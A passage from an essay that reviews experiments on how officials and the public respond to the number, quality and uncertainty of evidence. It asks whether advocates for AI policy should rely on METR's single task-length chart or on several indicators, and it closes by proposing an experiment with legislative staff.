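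Weaver, Hock and Garcia tested the idea on real public campaigns. Among 34 smokers, those who read ten reasons to quit from the US National Institutes of Health rated their inclination to quit at 3.9 out of 7, while those who read only the two strongest reasons rated it at 5.4, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Among 107 students, those who read an election office's ten reasons to vote rated their likelihood of voting at 5.5 on average, while those who read only the best three rated it at 6.3, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. When the researchers asked another 34 people which smoking campaign would work better, 88 percent picked the longer list.

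In a third study, on reasons to exercise, the shorter list worked better only for students who enjoy thinking hard. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's results and suggests that weak indicators hurt an argument most with the most careful readers. All three samples were small, though, and the researchers measured people's intentions rather than their behavior.

The effect may also depend on whether people see the alternatives. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about a replication with 403 people, reports that people who judged options separately again preferred the one with less, by 0.3 to 1.0 standard deviations. People who can compare two options tend to notice that one contains more. An advocate choosing between two drafts of a briefing can compare them, but the official receives only one.

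### When a list looks like a sales pitch

Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson found another reason to limit the number of claims. They gave people up to six favorable claims about consumer products and a politician. When people knew that the source wanted to persuade them, their impressions improved up to the third claim, but the fourth made them skeptical of all the claims, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014). The consultancy Influence at Work describes a similar result for a charity appeal. Two selfish reasons to give worked, and so did two altruistic ones, but people given all four were much less willing to donate because they recognized an attempt to influence them.

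Three is not a universal limit. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced the effect only among people who did not picture the product. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) found that a long list makes its author seem both more expert and more intent on persuading, impressions that probably have opposite effects on how persuasive the list is.

Recent evidence also favors giving people plenty of information. *Bots facts and persuasion* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI chatbots tried to change people's political views. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or moral arguments, or simply told them to be persuasive. Instructions to supply new information worked best. But unlike a page of charts, a chatbot can choose its facts to suit the person and answer objections.

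### Why officials may react differently

Few of these participants resembled the people who write AI policy. They were mostly students, university staff and online consumers, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Officials have to defend their decisions, and they often have staff to check the evidence and opponents who will attack it. That should make officials more like the students who expected to take the exam.

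In most of the experiments, one source also made all the claims, whereas AI indicators can come from separate organizations. In the 1980s, Stephen Harkins and Petty found that three arguments persuaded students more when they came from three people than when they came from one. The advantage disappeared when students believed the three people had worked as a committee. So people sometimes give more weight to independent sources, at least when they know the sources are independent.

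### One study against five

The closest test with policy professionals took place at a one-day event in Washington. Nellis, Dunning and colleagues (2018), in *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, recruited 55 people who worked on democracy and development, mostly in nonprofits and government. The evidence came from six coordinated experiments, which found that information about politicians' performance had little or no effect on voters in poorer countries.

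Each participant attended four short presentations in random order. One gave the result of a single experiment and another gave the pooled result of five. The third described an older study from Brazil that had found a large effect, and the last contained no relevant results. After each presentation, participants predicted the outcome of an experiment they had not yet heard about and divided an imaginary $1 million among three programs.

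Compared with the irrelevant presentation, the pooled result significantly changed four of the six outcomes, and the single experiment changed none. When Nellis and colleagues compared the pooled result directly with the single experiment, however, it did significantly better on only one outcome, the division of the money. Each comparison used fewer than 50 people, so the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The event therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from presenting several studies.

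The share of participants who correctly predicted no significant effect on people's votes rose from 27 to 71 percent. Yet 61 percent still thought that bad news about a politician would make voters somewhat less likely to support that politician. The share of money for such programs fell by only six percentage points. Officials could similarly come to accept METR's trend without changing what they would do about it.

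### What local officials reward

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with less encouraging results for advocates with several indicators. In November 2025, the researchers showed 1,713 US local government employees summaries of imaginary programs. Each summary had 15 randomly varied entries, including the size of the effect, the research method, the cost and the political context. The officials then said which program, if any, they would recommend.

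| Difference between programs | Effect on the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| Favorable instead of unfavorable politics | +8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomized experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2, which could be chance |

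A successful replication made no meaningful difference unless it found an even larger effect than the original study. This matters because a second or third indicator mostly provides confirmation. Officials also rated research about a third of a standard deviation higher when it found large effects, although the method was no better. Similarly, a steep line could make METR's method seem more reliable than a shallow one would.

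The experiment may understate the value of confirmation. Replication was one line among 15, with no explanation of which errors it made less likely. Only 0.7 percent of the people invited took part, and 2.5 percent of those held elected office. The Washington participants had each study explained to them, and 60 percent described themselves as at least somewhat proficient in statistics. This may be why Spohn and colleagues found officials very impressed by large effects while Nellis and colleagues found no sign of this.

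Other officials do care about some aspects of quality. In a study of US education officials, Nakajima (2021) found that they preferred larger studies and ones from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational research. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that policymakers would accept a program with a smaller estimated effect on school enrollment if a local expert recommended it (5.4 percentage points smaller) or if the evaluation came from the same country (6.4 points smaller). A British official might therefore give more weight to the AI Security Institute's figures than to METR's, even if the two were equally sound.

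### When more evidence widens a disagreement

Politicians also interpret evidence in light of what they already believe. Dahlmann and Petersen describe this in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. They asked 954 Danish city councilors whether a public or a private provider had better results, using figures that supported only one correct answer. One experiment compared success rates of about 83 and 75 percent for rehabilitation after injuries, and varied whether the councilors saw one, three or five such comparisons.

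When the private provider was better, the strongest supporters of private services answered correctly more often than the strongest supporters of public services, by 28 percentage points with one comparison and 50 points with five. The additional evidence mostly helped people who liked its conclusion. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant.

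Dahlmann and Petersen still expect clear evidence to change politicians' minds if it persists for years. Party loyalty may also be a smaller problem for AI capability than for AI policy. It did not stop Sanders or the White House from believing the trend, since both accepted the same doubling time. It would probably matter more for evidence about harm, because that evidence favors one side's policy.

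### Evidence that led to action

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for research findings, changed their beliefs after receiving them, and valued studies with larger samples more. In a second experiment, the researchers invited mayors to a session about sending taxpayers reminder letters, which ended with a printed summary. Columbia Business School reports that officials who attended were 33 percent more likely to have adopted the letters 15 to 24 months later. The increase was 10 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 30 to 40 percent.

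This is the best evidence that a short, clear presentation of research can change what governments do. But the letters were cheap and simple, and they probably offended few people, unlike a ban on data centers. The researchers also did not vary how many studies supported the advice.

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked officials how much they valued programs with different impacts. The sample was 192 federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. A 1 percent larger impact raised the value officials placed on a program by about 0.33 percent (an elasticity of 0.33). If that holds over a wide range, doubling a program's impact would raise its perceived value by only 26 percent.

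Two aids raised the elasticity to 0.53, meaning that doubling a program's impact would raise its perceived value by about 44 percent. One showed programs side by side, somewhat as a dashboard does, and the other combined several features of a program's impact into one number, like a composite index. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that, in a sample of the general public, the side-by-side display increased the elasticity by 0.25 and the combined number increased it by 0.17. That difference is too small to show which aid works better. The aids also made people more certain of their answers, which would be a drawback if the underlying figures were wrong.

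All of these experiments concern social programs. No published experiment appears to have tested how legislators or their staff respond to different sets of evidence about AI progress.

### What happens after an attack

An official who hears a sound criticism of a chart should lose as much confidence in it as the criticism justifies, but people often lose less. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had students read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many students still used the materials to explain the fire, although fewer did so if the reports offered another cause. People can therefore keep relying on a retracted figure even when they remember the retraction.

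A message can also remind people of an attack on it. In seven experiments with 3,679 adults, Cialdini and colleagues (2021) tested rebuttals designed to resemble the original message, so that seeing the original would remind people of the rebuttal. People then thought less of the original's source, and donations to a political cause also changed. The unemployment chart with the real figures drawn over it could have worked the same way. A famous chart is especially vulnerable because people see it often, and each viewing could remind them of the criticism. The experiments tested rebuttals to dishonest messages, though, so an honest chart might suffer less.

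Warning people in advance about an attack on a message can preserve some of the message's effect. In a 2017 study of about 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. When participants also saw a misleading petition that denied the consensus, the gain almost disappeared. A general warning before the petition preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed explanation of the petition's flaws preserved about two thirds.

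The attack in that experiment resembles an attack on one famous number, but it was false, so the warning could refute it. Some criticisms of METR's chart are correct, so an honest warning would have to concede them and explain which claims still hold. Nobody seems to have tested whether this protects a claim as well as a refutation does.

Admitting a weakness may help with some audiences. *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) found that consumers sometimes liked a product more when an otherwise positive description included a minor fault. This happened when people processed the information with little effort, so the finding gives little reason to expect the same from an official who reads the evidence closely.

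### Does stating uncertainty cost trust?

Advocates who leave out confidence intervals for fear of seeming unsure are mostly exaggerating the risk, according to five experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020. The experiments, including one on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Vague verbal statements reduced trust more than numerical ranges did.

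However, officials may pay too little attention to the ranges. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank and found that participants were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals. Vivalt's *Variance neglect* describes this as a failure to account adequately for an estimate's spread. Participants also changed their beliefs more in response to good news about a program than to bad news.

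Together, these results suggest that including an interval has little downside but isn't enough. An official who read METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 may remember the 14.5 hours but not the wide interval around it. The later correction to 12 hours would then seem to reveal a serious error.

### The case for a single chart

The best argument for using one chart is that officials have little time. An official with five minutes for AI can learn what one chart's axes mean and what 50 percent success implies, but would have only a minute each for five charts. A single chart is also easier to remember and to describe to a colleague. Supporters and opponents of a policy both know the chart, so they can argue about what to do without first agreeing on a measurement.

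The experiments partly support using a single chart. Effect size influenced local officials far more than any sign of quality did, and one session on one policy changed what Brazilian mayors did. Advocates for a single chart can also cite the averaging studies, in which adding lower-quality material reduced the effect of the best material.

But inattentive people may be the most impressed by quantity, as Petty and Cacioppo's students were, so one chart isn't always the better choice for readers with little time. Careful readers are the most likely to notice that a case depends on a single measurement. For them, the evidence favors two or three indicators of similar quality over one or ten. The Washington experiment weakly supports this.

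These studies don't show whether one chart or several indicators would remain more persuasive after criticism. Most studies of persuasion don't test what happens when someone attacks the evidence, and the studies of attacks test one message at a time. No published study appears to compare one AI chart with a set of indicators before and after a methodological attack.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could run that comparison with legislative staff. A third would see METR's chart alone. Another third would see it with two good indicators that could be wrong in different ways, such as forecasting contests and workers' ratings, and the rest would see it with two weaker indicators. Without the last group, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of more evidence from the effect of better evidence.

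Everyone would then estimate the probability that each of the four claims about AI's rise, rate, dates and harm is true, and rate their support for a testing institute and for a moratorium. Next, some would read that METR's figures for how long tasks take people are five times too high. Others would read about a flaw common to all the indicators, and a comparison group would read something irrelevant. Everyone would answer the same questions again right after reading and two weeks later.

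The main result would be

protection = fall in belief with one chart − fall in belief with several indicators

If belief in rapid progress fell from 70 to 50 percent with one chart and from 75 to 68 percent with three indicators, the protection from using three indicators would be 13 percentage points (20 − 7). The comparison group would show how much answers drift without any attack.

The experiment has to compare how much each criticism changes officials' confidence with how much change the criticism justifies. A criticism that the human times are too long by a constant factor should barely weaken the belief that capability is rising, so a large fall in that belief would show that the argument is rhetorically fragile. A flaw common to all the indicators should reduce confidence in every group. If officials who saw three indicators stayed confident even then, the indicators would have made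 them stubborn rather than well informed.

Recruiting enough people would be the main difficulty. If the protection is 5 percentage points and individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting the protection requires about 250 people in each of two groups who read the same attack. Subtracting the drift in two comparison groups raises the total to about 2,000, because each group adds noise. At the response rate of Spohn and colleagues, that would take roughly 266,000 invitations, far more people than Congress employs.

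A smaller event like the one in Washington could get much higher participation but would detect only large effects. Researchers could also start with state and local officials, who are more numerous, though the results might not apply to the people who write national AI laws.
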